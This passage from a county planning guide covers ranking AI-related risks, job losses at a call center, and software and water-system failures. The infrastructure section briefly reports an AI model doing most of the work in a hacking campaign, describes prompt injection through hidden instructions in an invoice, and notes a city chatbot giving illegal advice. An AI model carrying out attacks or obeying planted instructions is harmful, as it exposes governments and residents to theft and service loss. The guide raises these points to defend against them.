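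The matrix ranks A first, although B costs seven times as much. Multiplying scores makes this ranking look more rigorous than it is. Krisper points out that the scores are only labels for categories, and a 6 has no unit.

Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which a military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The standard would rate the first as a medium risk and the second as a high risk, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

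Risk matrices perform worst when frequent events are mild and severe events are rare, as is the case for most risks. Cox illustrated this with a two-by-two matrix in which frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. An event with severity 0.10 has frequency 0.65. The matrix rates it a medium risk because its frequency is high, but the product of the two values is only 0.065. An event with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.40. The matrix rates it a low risk because both values are low, but their product is 0.14, more than twice as large. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so a manager would rank them more accurately by flipping a coin than by using the matrix.

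Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix for twelve hazards of blood transfusion in Canada, using infection rates from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about, and the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3. Even so, the matrix put none of the twelve real hazards in the wrong order by color. They got a reversal only by adding made-up data points that fitted the pattern of the real ones. They recommend using the matrix to inform decisions but not to drive them.

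That is reasonable advice for a hospital with infection data. The county has no comparable data, so to fill in a matrix it would have to guess both the likelihood and the consequences of each risk. A consequence ranking requires guessing only the consequences, in hours, people and dollars that a resident can dispute. Its severity estimates are still subjective, and like the matrices Cox criticized, it doesn't tell the commissioners how to divide the money.

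### What to borrow from state plans

A county can use much of its state's planning work, as long as it draws its own conclusions. FEMA's *State Mitigation Planning Policy Guide* (2022) requires a state's mitigation plan to identify the state's own buildings, critical facilities and community lifelines, meaning basic services such as power and communications. The county can check that list for anything its functions depend on, such as a state radio tower or data network.

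The state's THIRA may be more useful, because it isn't limited to natural hazards. FEMA restricts access to the data it collects but says that jurisdictions can share their own assessments freely, so the emergency manager can ask the state for its cyberattack scenario and adapt it. The state's view of local needs is less reliable. State officials told Barnosky and colleagues that information about local capabilities gets distorted when the state combines it, and the gaps that states reported had little in common with those their large urban areas reported. States probably know even less about the needs of small rural counties.

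Local detail is often missing from state hazard plans too. Habets and colleagues found that only 27 of the 50 plans looked below the state level at hazard risk or social vulnerability (how poverty, age or disability makes a hazard worse for some people), and seven looked at both. Depending on whether the 27 include those seven, either 23 or 16 plans looked at neither. In those states, a county can't use the plan to see how it differs from its neighbors.

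Local governments without modeling staff are better off not using risk scores. FEMA's National Risk Index rates communities for natural disasters, so it has no AI score to copy, and even its existing scores are hard to use. *Disaster Risk*, a September 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA had not considered what emergency managers would need to apply the results to decisions. FEMA also hadn't consistently tested how much the scores change when the data or methods change.

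Borrowing a list of hazards works well for weather because storms cross county lines. More than half of the natural hazards in every local plan that Barnosky and colleagues compared also appeared in the state's plan. Software contracts are less tied to geography, so a state's list of AI risks may not fit every county. The planning guide requires a local plan that omits a relevant hazard from the state plan to explain why in a short note. The county could do the same for AI, writing one sentence for each risk it omits from the state's list.

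### The invented county's ranking

The emergency manager and the clerk interview the water operator, the dispatcher and whoever sends out notices, then fill in the worksheet below. All of its figures are assumptions, including the number of people who use the town water system (4,000).

| Function | Depends on | Longest tolerable interruption | Expected repair time | Tested fallback | Shortfall |
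| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town water | Pump control software, one operator | 14 hours, the water in the tank | 48 hours | None; the operator has never started the pumps by hand | 34 hours |
| Emergency dispatch | Dispatch software, phone lines | 1 minute | 24 hours | Neighboring county takes the calls at once; tested in April | None |
| Trusted emergency notices | Text alerts, county website | 1 hour | 6 hours to correct a false notice | None | 5 hours |
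| Income from the customer-service center | One company's head office | 30 days | 120 days to find other work | None | 90 days |
| County payroll | Payroll vendor, bank | 3 days | 15 days | None; the clerk has never asked the bank to repeat last month's payments | 12 days |
| Payments to vendors | Email approvals, one clerk | None; the bank may not recover a wrong payment | Not applicable | None | Up to $150,000 |

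Dispatch is the most urgent function in the table, but it drops off the list because its fallback works. A matrix that scored only the severity of losing dispatch would have ranked it near the top.

Multiplying people by days of shortfall would combine the rest into a single number, about 5,700 for the water failure (4,000 × 34 ÷ 24) and 27,000 for the closure of the center (300 × 90). The closure would rank first only because this measure treats a day without water as no worse than a day without a paycheck. The measure also ignores unemployment benefits, which would replace part of the pay. Putting danger to life first is a value judgment too, and the commissioners should confirm it before they see the results. They might reasonably decide that losing 8% of the county's jobs is worse than two days of bottled water.

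With danger to life first, the ranking is:

1. **The pump software fails and the town runs out of water.** The hydrants run dry along with the taps, so a house fire on the second day could kill someone.
2. **A false evacuation or drinking-water notice spreads during an emergency.** It could reach all 9,000 residents, but the dangerous period is shorter.
3. **The customer-service center closes.** Nobody is in immediate danger, but 300 households lose income for months, far more than any other risk on the list would affect for that long.
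4. **The payroll system fails.** County employees wait almost two weeks too long for their pay, including the deputies and dispatchers the county needs in every other emergency.
5. **The clerk pays a forged invoice.** The worst case is about 1.25% of the general fund, which would hurt, but the county could absorb it.

The two should each rank the risks separately before they compare notes. If they disagree about the order of two neighboring risks, that order probably doesn't matter much, but they should talk again about any risk that one ranks first and the other fifth. The top of the list can also change quickly, since a tank that held two days of water, or one successful drill, would eliminate the shortfall for the first risk.

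### Testing actions against several scenarios

Planners speak of deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on how likely an event is or even on how it would come about. AI's effect on a particular town's employer is a fair example. One way to plan under deep uncertainty with little work is to write a few scenarios of about half a page each and check whether each proposed action would help in each one. One scenario should have no AI shock, since the county will still face other emergencies, such as ice storms.

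| Action | First-year cost | Center closes | Software outage stops pumps and payroll | False notice during a flood | Ice storm, no AI shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper list of key contacts and contracts | $240 | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Two pump drills | $480 | No | Helps | No | Helps, with a generator |
| Rule to call back before acting on a payment request or public notice | $160 | No | No | Helps | Helps against repair scams |
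| Reserve for lost revenue and emergency repairs | $150,000 set aside | Helps | Helps | No | Helps |
| Subscription to software that detects fake images and audio | $15,000 | No | No | Might help | No |

The paper list is an easy choice because it helps in all four scenarios and takes someone six hours. The detection software is nearly as easy to reject. Counting scenarios shouldn't decide everything, though. The pump drills help in only two, but they address the first listed risk for $480. The reserve helps in three, but it uses money the county could spend on roads, so the table can inform that budget decision but not settle it.

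The weakness of this method is that people write scenarios they already know how to handle. An emergency manager will probably write four that call for an emergency response. The clerk should write at least one, and so should someone from outside the courthouse, ideally someone who works at the center.

### Attaching actions to triggers

Another method that takes few resources is to postpone an action until a trigger shows that the county needs it. A trigger is an observable event or number, agreed in advance, that starts the planned action. Nobody then has to decide in the middle of a crisis whether things are bad enough to act.

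| Risk | Trigger | Who watches | Action | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | No pump readings for 2 hours | Water operator | Start the pumps by hand | 4 hours |
| False notice | Two residents report the same notice, and the county didn't send it | Dispatcher | Post a correction everywhere and call the radio station | 30 minutes |
| Center closes | The company announces 30 or more layoffs, or has a year left on its lease and won't discuss renewal | Emergency manager | Call the company and the state workforce agency | 2 working days |
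| Payroll | The system is down at noon two days before payday | Clerk | Ask the bank to repeat last month's payments | Same day |
| Forged invoice | Any request to change a vendor's bank details | Clerk | Call the vendor at the number on the paper list | Before paying |

A trigger is only useful if it leaves enough time:

warning time ≥ time to decide + time to act

The water trigger passes this test because two hours of waiting and four of work leave eight hours of water in the tank. A ten-minute trigger would leave more, but if the data link drops for half an hour every month, the operator would make twelve pointless trips a year and eventually stop going.

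Counties overlook the time it takes to decide. If an action needs a vote and the commissioners meet monthly, the county can lose up to a month before anything starts. The commissioners can avoid this by approving the actions when they adopt the annex, with a spending limit for each. The table includes the lease trigger for a similar reason. A layoff announcement may come too late for the county to do much except help people apply for benefits.

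Some AI shocks give no warning. A forged invoice looks like an ordinary one until the real vendor calls to ask for its money. The trigger for checking therefore has to be a routine event, so the clerk has to call the vendor to confirm every request to change bank details.

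## Planning for job losses

The hypothetical county's assessment assumed that the customer-service center would close all at once. Data from late 2026 suggest that the loss would be more gradual. Where AI seems to have reduced employment, employers have mostly left jobs unfilled and laid off relatively few people. A county that waits for a layoff announcement could lose half the center's jobs without receiving one.

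### What employers have done so far

Payroll records give the most detailed evidence on how AI is affecting jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, through June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and found no widespread displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

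Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The loss came mainly from reduced hiring, and older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap narrows when they account for education, part of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Their sample also leans toward large firms, but that matters less for a 300-person call center, which usually belongs to one.

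Unemployment data fit the same pattern. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022. People in those occupations aren't losing jobs any faster but take longer to find new ones. AI exposure is only part of the reason job finding has slowed. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute about half of the national decline in job finding since mid-2023 to workers with less exposure. Whatever the cause, the 120 days that the invented county allowed for laid-off workers to find other work may not be enough.

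The number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI can change sharply from month to month. According to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), U.S. employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, although the total for the first eleven months was 41% lower than a year earlier. Companies attributed 28% of the November cuts to AI, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, puts the number at 20,992, more than 16 times October's figure, which was therefore about 1,300 at most. AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown that much in a month. A few large announcements, and the reasons companies choose to give, can greatly change the monthly count.

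White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also report a larger estimate of 1.5 million "missing" white-collar jobs. That estimate depends on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap.

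### Call centers and back offices

The evidence of decline is stronger for customer service. The number of U.S. customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. The number of general secretaries fell by 1.8%, while total employment rose by 0.8%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that customer service jobs will decline 5% between 2025 and 2035, but the occupation lost nearly that much in the year before the forecast begins. Unless the decline slows sharply, the forecast understates the losses, so the ten-year figure shouldn't reassure a county. BLS also expects about 289,500 openings a year, all of them to replace people who leave, but those openings will exist only if employers decide to replace them.

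Insurers, which employ many people in claims and billing offices, announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026. Blumenfeld reports that this exceeded their previous monthly record, set in November 2008.

Worldwide, call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The decline began in high-income countries. In November, The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that the Philippine outsourcing industry was still adding jobs. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes American companies still sending call center work abroad. The invented call center could therefore lose jobs to a chatbot, to workers in the Philippines, or to both. The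 county's response is much the same in each case, except where an aid program covers only job losses from a particular cause.

Losing half the invented call center's 300 jobs is a severe case for the county to plan around, not a prediction. One study of a large call center found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15%. At that rate, a center with the same number of calls would need about 87% of its staff (1 ÷ 1.15), and the invented center would lose 39 jobs. That assistant helped human agents with their calls, but newer systems can take calls themselves. Revelio Labs reports that the head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, thinks AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50%, though executives have reason to overestimate such savings.

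### The case for smaller losses

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), gives the best evidence for skepticism about AI-driven job losses. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, split evenly between gains and losses. Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs also began to fall in 2022, when AI models were still weak and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates.

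Later work has found similar results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

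SIEPR and Kaymak disagree about whether unemployment has risen faster in occupations exposed to AI. This may be partly because measures of exposure rank occupations differently, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) instead measured companies' exposure by how closely their share prices moved with the use of AI agents. At companies with exposure one standard deviation higher, job ads grew 2.11% more slowly over the next six months, and the slowdown was mostly in non-senior jobs. The measure is indirect, because share prices move for many reasons.

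AI had probably not reduced total employment much by late 2026. National unemployment was 4.1% in October. Forecasts vary much more than measurements do. SIEPR cites a prediction by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that unemployment could reach 20%. The labor economist Guy Berger doubts that AI will cause persistent mass unemployment, but in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he still expects rapid change in particular roles. That would be enough to hurt a county that depends on one call center.

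### Estimating local exposure from free data

The emergency manager can gather four kinds of information in about a day. The official statistics are the easiest to find but the least reliable for a county of 9,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes job counts by occupation every year, most recently in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers May 2025. It doesn't publish separate counts for small counties. Counts for rural counties are combined into regional totals. For example, the East Georgia nonmetropolitan area has 930 customer service jobs, according to WageDex's *Customer Service Representatives in East Georgia nonmetropolitan area*.

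Estimating a county's jobs from a larger area's job mix can produce large errors. Customer service representatives hold about 2.6 million of the country's roughly 156 million jobs, or 1.7%. At that share, the invented county would have 63 customer service workers among its 3,800 jobs. It has 300 in one building, nearly five times as many.

**Exposure scores.** Researchers score an occupation by looking at its tasks. A widely used version, by Eloundou and others, is:

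exposure = share of tasks that a language model alone could speed up + 0.5 × share that it could speed up only with extra software

"Speed up" means cutting the time a task takes by at least half without losing quality. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which a model alone could speed up 8 and a model with extra software another 6, the second group counts half and the score is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. A score of 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of the jobs will disappear. The scores rely partly on ratings by GPT-4, a model from 2023, so they may understate what current agents can do. They are good enough to separate the county's jobs that are mostly office and phone work from the rest, but the emergency manager could also do this without them.

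Calling the five largest employers gives better information than either dataset. The emergency manager asks each one how many people work there, how many do office or phone work, who decides on staffing, and when the lease ends. Employers may refuse to answer or may not know their head office's plans, but the headcount alone would have revealed the 300 jobs that were not visible in the regional data.

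**Workers' capacity to adapt.** The same layoff hurts a 30-year-old with savings much less than a 58-year-old without any. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, Brookings, 2026) rates workers' capacity to adapt in 356 occupations using four factors: their savings, their age, the population density of where they live, and how well their skills transfer to growing occupations. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million have above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, many of them office clerks, secretaries and receptionists, combine high exposure with low capacity, and 86% of this group are women.

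The total depends on how the researchers calculate it. Manning and Aguirre's working paper, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), gives 6.1 million, while the abstract of their book chapter gives 3.3 million.

The share of workers in this vulnerable group ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across metropolitan areas and tends to be higher in small metros, college towns and state capitals. In the invented county, that would be 91 to 262 people, which is too wide a range to plan with. The index also gives every worker in an occupation the same score, although a clerk in a remote county has fewer places to apply than a clerk in a city. The manager can get a better local estimate by asking the center what share of its staff is over 55 and what share commutes from elsewhere, then counting the office jobs on offer within a 45-minute drive.

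Manning and colleagues' list of vulnerable occupations includes municipal clerks, license clerks and payroll clerks. A county that saves money by not replacing its own clerks may therefore hurt the people least able to move, and lose staff who could run its services by hand.

### What the invented county could lose

If the center cuts 150 of its 300 jobs, the first loss is the workers' pay. The national median for customer service work is $44,770 a year, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, but the East Georgia figure of $35,950 is more realistic for a rural county.

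Some other jobs will disappear too, because the center's workers spend money locally. A local job multiplier is the total number of jobs lost for each job cut directly. *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland, Upjohn Institute, 2019) puts typical values between 1.3 and 1.7. The lower figure suits a county whose residents do much of their shopping elsewhere.

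The rest of the estimate uses invented tax figures. The county keeps a 2% sales tax, and residents spend 30% of their pay on taxable goods inside the county. The center's building brings in $60,000 a year in property tax, and the building's assessed value falls by a quarter if half the staff go and by half if the center closes. One in ten affected workers falls behind on a $900 property tax bill.

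| | Half the jobs go | The center closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs at the center | 150 | 300 |
| Other local jobs, at a multiplier of 1.3 | 45 | 90 |
| Share of the county's 3,800 jobs | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Lost pay at the center | $5.39 million | $10.79 million |
| Lost pay in other jobs, at $30,000 each | $1.35 million | $2.70 million |
| Lost sales tax | $40,000 | $81,000 |
| Lost property tax on the building | $15,000 | $30,000 |
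| Late property tax from households | $18,000 | $35,000 |
| Total revenue lost or delayed in a year | $73,000 | $146,000 |
| Share of the $12 million general fund | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The county's budget loses about $73,000, while its workers lose $6.7 million. The budget loss is minor, so commissioners who look only at revenue would overlook the much larger loss to workers. The $150,000 reserve in the county's list of possible actions would cover a full year after a closure.

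The tax system affects the revenue loss more than the multiplier does. The half cut reduces revenue by $61,000 with a multiplier of 1.0 and by $89,000 with a multiplier of 1.7. In a state where the county levies a 1% income tax, the same cut would cost another $67,000, nearly doubling the total.

If a third of the center's workers live in the next county, a good part of the lost spending will happen there instead of locally. The Census Bureau's free OnTheMap tool estimates where a place's workers live. Unemployment benefits also reduce the local loss, typically replacing about half of a worker's pay, up to a cap, for as long as 26 weeks in most states. If all 150 workers drew benefits for the full period, they would recover up to $1.3 million, about a quarter of the first year's lost pay at the center.

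People who quit usually can't claim unemployment benefits, though, and neither can a 20-year-old the center never hired. If the center shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled, the county loses the same payroll over time but gets almost none of this support.

### Why a layoff notice may never come

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a site or unit with 50 or more full-time workers. They must also give notice of a mass layoff, which means one affecting at least 500 workers at a site, or at least 50 if they make up at least 33% of its staff. Employers must notify the workers or their union, the state and the chief elected official of the local government.

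At the invented center, 33% of the 300 workers is 99, so the company could lay off 98 without notice. More than 90 days later, it could lay off 66 of the remaining 202, just under 33%, again without notice. The two layoffs would cut 164 jobs, more than half the center. Cuts within the same 90 days generally count together, so a company can't split one layoff into weekly batches to avoid giving notice. Some states have stricter rules, including New York, which requires 90 days' notice and covers smaller employers.

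The Act doesn't count resignations or retirements, and this may be the larger gap. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts annual turnover in American contact centers at 30 to 45%. If the center stops hiring and a share *a* of its staff leaves each year, the time until half the jobs are gone is:

years = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *a*)

At 30% turnover this takes 1.9 years, and at 45% it takes 1.2 years. A rural center where people have few other job options probably loses staff more slowly. At 15% it would take more than four years, which would give the county much more time to respond if someone noticed the losses.

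Official data may not help anyone notice job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its quarterly count of jobs by county and industry about five months after each quarter ends, and it withholds figures that would reveal a single employer's numbers. It would probably withhold the call center figures for a county with only one call center.

State trackers of AI job losses are incomplete. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notice form in 2025, but the data cover only layoffs large enough to require a notice, and companies decide how to answer. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and unfilled jobs than in layoffs. A tracker based on layoff notices would miss both, so a county shouldn't wait for its state to publish one before planning for job losses.

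The annex's existing trigger is 30 announced layoffs, so the annex also needs a trigger that works when jobs disappear without an announcement. The simplest is the center's headcount, which the emergency manager can ask for every quarter.

### What helped places that lost a main employer

Military base closures are the closest precedent for AI-driven job losses, because in each case a decision made elsewhere removed a large employer from a community. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures*, Mark Hooker and Michael Knetter found that communities on average lost the jobs on the base but few others, a smaller loss than a multiplier of 1.3 would imply. Income per person changed little.

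The study of base closures probably makes the outlook for a town losing a call center seem better than it is. Soldiers did some of their shopping on the base and left the area when it closed, so local shops lost less business and fewer people were left looking for work. The call center's workers will stay in town. The Defense Department also gave affected communities grants to pay for planners and reuse plans, and often gave them the land and buildings as well. The study can't show how much the planning grants contributed, and the property may have mattered more. A county that loses a call center won't receive property such as a runway.

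Average outcomes after military base closures also hide the places that did badly. Limestone, Maine, lost Loring Air Force Base in 1994, and its population fell from about 9,900 in 1990 to about 2,400 in 2000, largely because military families left. The Defense Department later opened a finance and accounting center on the site, with several hundred jobs, but these are back-office jobs of the kind that AI may now reduce.

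Every state has a **rapid response** team, paid for with federal workforce money, that visits employers before or soon after a layoff. The team explains unemployment benefits, health insurance and job search help to workers, often on site and during working hours. This costs the county nothing and reaches workers before they disperse. Researchers have studied rapid response much less than training, so the case for it rests more on its low cost than on proven results. It also does little when an employer shrinks through turnover, because workers leave at different times.

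**Trade Adjustment Assistance** offered training and extended income support to people who lost jobs because of trade. Equitable Growth (2026) describes it as the American policy with the longest history of helping workers after targeted job losses. Comparing participants with other laid-off workers is misleading because the two groups differ. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* avoids this problem by using the fact that some of the investigators who decided which groups of workers qualified were more lenient than others, and groups were assigned to them almost at random. Workers who qualified because of a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though the yearly gain faded to nothing by the end of the decade.

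That is a large effect for a government program, but the program combined training with income support, so the result doesn't show that training alone would work. An earlier government-funded evaluation found that participants earned less than similar unemployed workers four years later. Hyman's method deals better with hidden differences between the groups, so his result deserves more weight. The invented county can't count on this kind of help, though, because Congress let the program's authority to accept new groups of workers expire in July 2022, and the program never covered people who lost their jobs to software.

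**Retraining.** Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, an essay on the history of public retraining in the United States, finds little evidence that the programs have worked. A large randomized trial of the main federal workforce program in the early 2010s partly supports this. One-to-one help from staff raised workers' earnings, but adding money for training didn't raise them further over the next two and a half years. Many people in the comparison groups found training elsewhere, which makes any benefit harder to detect.

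Programs that train people for specific jobs in one industry have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviews randomized trials in which participants earned 14 to 39% more in the year after training. These programs screened applicants carefully and worked with employers who had vacancies, mostly in large cities. A rural county may have enough applicants but too few vacancies. City leaders told Rice that some local graduates have credentials for jobs that don't exist nearby. If the main problem is that people are slow to find work, as Kaymak's results suggest, training may change who gets the few openings without adding any.

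The county should ask its community college for a course only after an employer has named the jobs it will fill. For example, a hospital's need for eight billing clerks is a better reason to start a class than general worry about AI. But billing is also exposed to AI, so the hospital should say whether it expects to still need those clerks in three years.

### Actions and triggers for a small government

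The actions below extend the annex's triggers and need no new staff.

| Trigger | Action | Who acts | Cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of each quarter | Call the five largest employers for headcounts, unfilled jobs and lease dates | Emergency manager | 2 hours, or $80; employers may refuse |
| The center has 30 fewer people than a year ago, or has advertised no jobs for 60 days | Meet the site manager and alert the state workforce agency | Emergency manager | 4 hours; the site manager may not know the head office's plans |
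| A legal notice or 30 announced layoffs | Ask for a rapid response visit before the last working day, and offer a room | Emergency manager | 6 hours; reaches only people who are laid off |
| The center has 75 fewer people than a year ago | Prepare a budget with $73,000 less revenue | Clerk | 8 hours; a forecast based on the assumptions above |
| The first layoffs take effect | Offer payment plans for property tax and water bills | Clerk | State law may limit the terms |
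| An employer names jobs it will fill | Ask the community college for a short course | Regional planning organization | Useless without the named jobs |
| The company confirms that it will leave | Draw on the reserve, seek planning money, and advertise the building | Commissioners | Federal planning money may not be open at the time |

The table leaves out a payment or tax break to keep the center open, which is the action commissioners are most likely to hear about. Bartik's review of research on business incentives estimated that a typical incentive changes between 2% and 25% of companies' decisions about where to locate or expand. Suppose the county offered $200,000 to save 150 jobs. If the offer had a 25% chance of changing the company's decision, it would save about 38 jobs on average, for roughly $5,300 each. With a 2% chance, it would save three on average, for about $67,000 each,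 which is more than the workers earn in a year.

A one-time payment also does little to discourage the company from replacing people with a chatbot, because the company reconsiders that choice every year. If the commissioners offer something anyway, they should require the company to report its headcount every quarter and repay the money if the headcount falls below an agreed number. This would give the company a reason to provide the figure that the county's triggers depend on.

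## Planning for failures of infrastructure and services

A county usually has months to respond when an employer shrinks, if someone is tracking the job losses. If a pump controller fails, the invented county has 14 hours before the water in the town's tank runs out. Software fails for many reasons, and in most of the local cases below nobody has shown that AI played a part. AI matters here mainly because it is likely to make failures more frequent.

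### How AI makes failures more likely

Software companies and independent researchers now use AI tools to search code for flaws, and they are finding many more. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) cites figures from Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security of about 4,274 newly disclosed flaws in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026. Rose thinks the increase comes from more people searching with better tools, not from software suddenly getting worse. Attackers couldn't practically use about 90% of the flaws, which leaves about 1,700 usable ones for that month, or 55 a day. A small county runs only a little of the affected software, but someone has to work out which part, and in the invented county that would be the clerk.

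Patching a serious flaw too late or too quickly carries risks. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so delay leaves systems exposed to attack. Google reported in November that criminals use language models to analyze patches and find the flaws they fix, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. But former security officials warned DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, that a rushed patch can break the system it protects.

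Attacks are also getting cheaper, which matters most to places that used to be too small to bother with. Heaton (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, an article for the National League of Cities, describes a hacking campaign in which the AI model Claude did 80 to 90% of the work before its maker, Anthropic, disrupted it. An attack pays when

chance of success × ransom > cost of the attack

Being small protects a county less than it did, because AI can make attacks cheaper. As a hypothetical example, suppose a small county would pay an attacker $20,000 and each attempt has a 5% chance of working. The attacker would make $1,000 per attempt on average, so an attack that takes $3,000 of labor isn't worthwhile. If AI does 80 to 90% of that labor and adds little cost, an attempt costs $300 to $600 and becomes profitable on average.

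The AI tools that a town uses can also fail. In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Heaton also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or a PDF and an AI assistant follows them. An invoice could carry a hidden instruction to send out the county's list of vendors. Limiting what the assistant can access protects better than asking staff to spot hidden instructions. The invented county could require a person's approval before any AI tool changes a pump setting, a payment or a public notice.

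Finally, many governments depend on the same few vendors. Topping (2026) reports in *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments* that a suspected cyber incident at CUSI, a utility billing company, interrupted bill payments in Texas, Illinois, California and Colorado in October 2026. Customers paid by cash or check instead. A town that closes its payment counter to save money loses this way of collecting water bills when the website is down.

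### The outages of November 2026

Several large organizations lost systems within a week in November 2026. Grantham-Philips and colleagues give the dates and causes as follows.

| Date | What failed | Cause given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 11 | Microsoft's email, Teams and other workplace tools, worldwide | A failed server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
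| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase transactions | A software bug that affected hardware |
| November 16 | United Airlines systems | None reported |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott's website and app sign-ins | A "technical issue" |
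| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA |

*What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) dates the start of the Microsoft outage a day later, to Thursday, November 12.

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals or other attackers caused them. The companies said the same of their own failures, and Microsoft added that its outage did not come from AI. Nobody has produced evidence that AI or an attack caused any of the seven. (Somebody did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate event.)

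The connection with AI is indirect and best supported for one of them. In October, AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and organizations everywhere rushed to patch it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this happened at the NSA.

In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) blames outages on decades of underinvestment in old systems and notes that big outages almost never turn out to be attacks. This fits with the explanation that patching causes outages, because old, poorly documented systems are the most likely to break when someone patches them in a hurry.

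The Microsoft failure mattered most for local governments. According to Quinlan, many lost email, and some also lost shared files and Teams. Those that lost shared files could not have opened a continuity plan stored only there. Rose also saw criminals set up lookalike web addresses during the outages to spread malware, so staff who searched online for a fix were at some risk.

### Attacks on small water systems

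The closest real match to the fictional county's top-ranked risk came in July 2026, when attackers targeted programmable logic controllers at water systems in at least seven states. These small computers read sensors and control pumps and valves. *How hackers attack municipal water systems* (Akoto, 2026) explains that small utilities connect them to the internet or a cellular network so that one employee can monitor distant pumps and a vendor can fix problems without a visit.

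The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set passwords on them, which locked the operators out. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Some utilities told residents to boil their water (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026).

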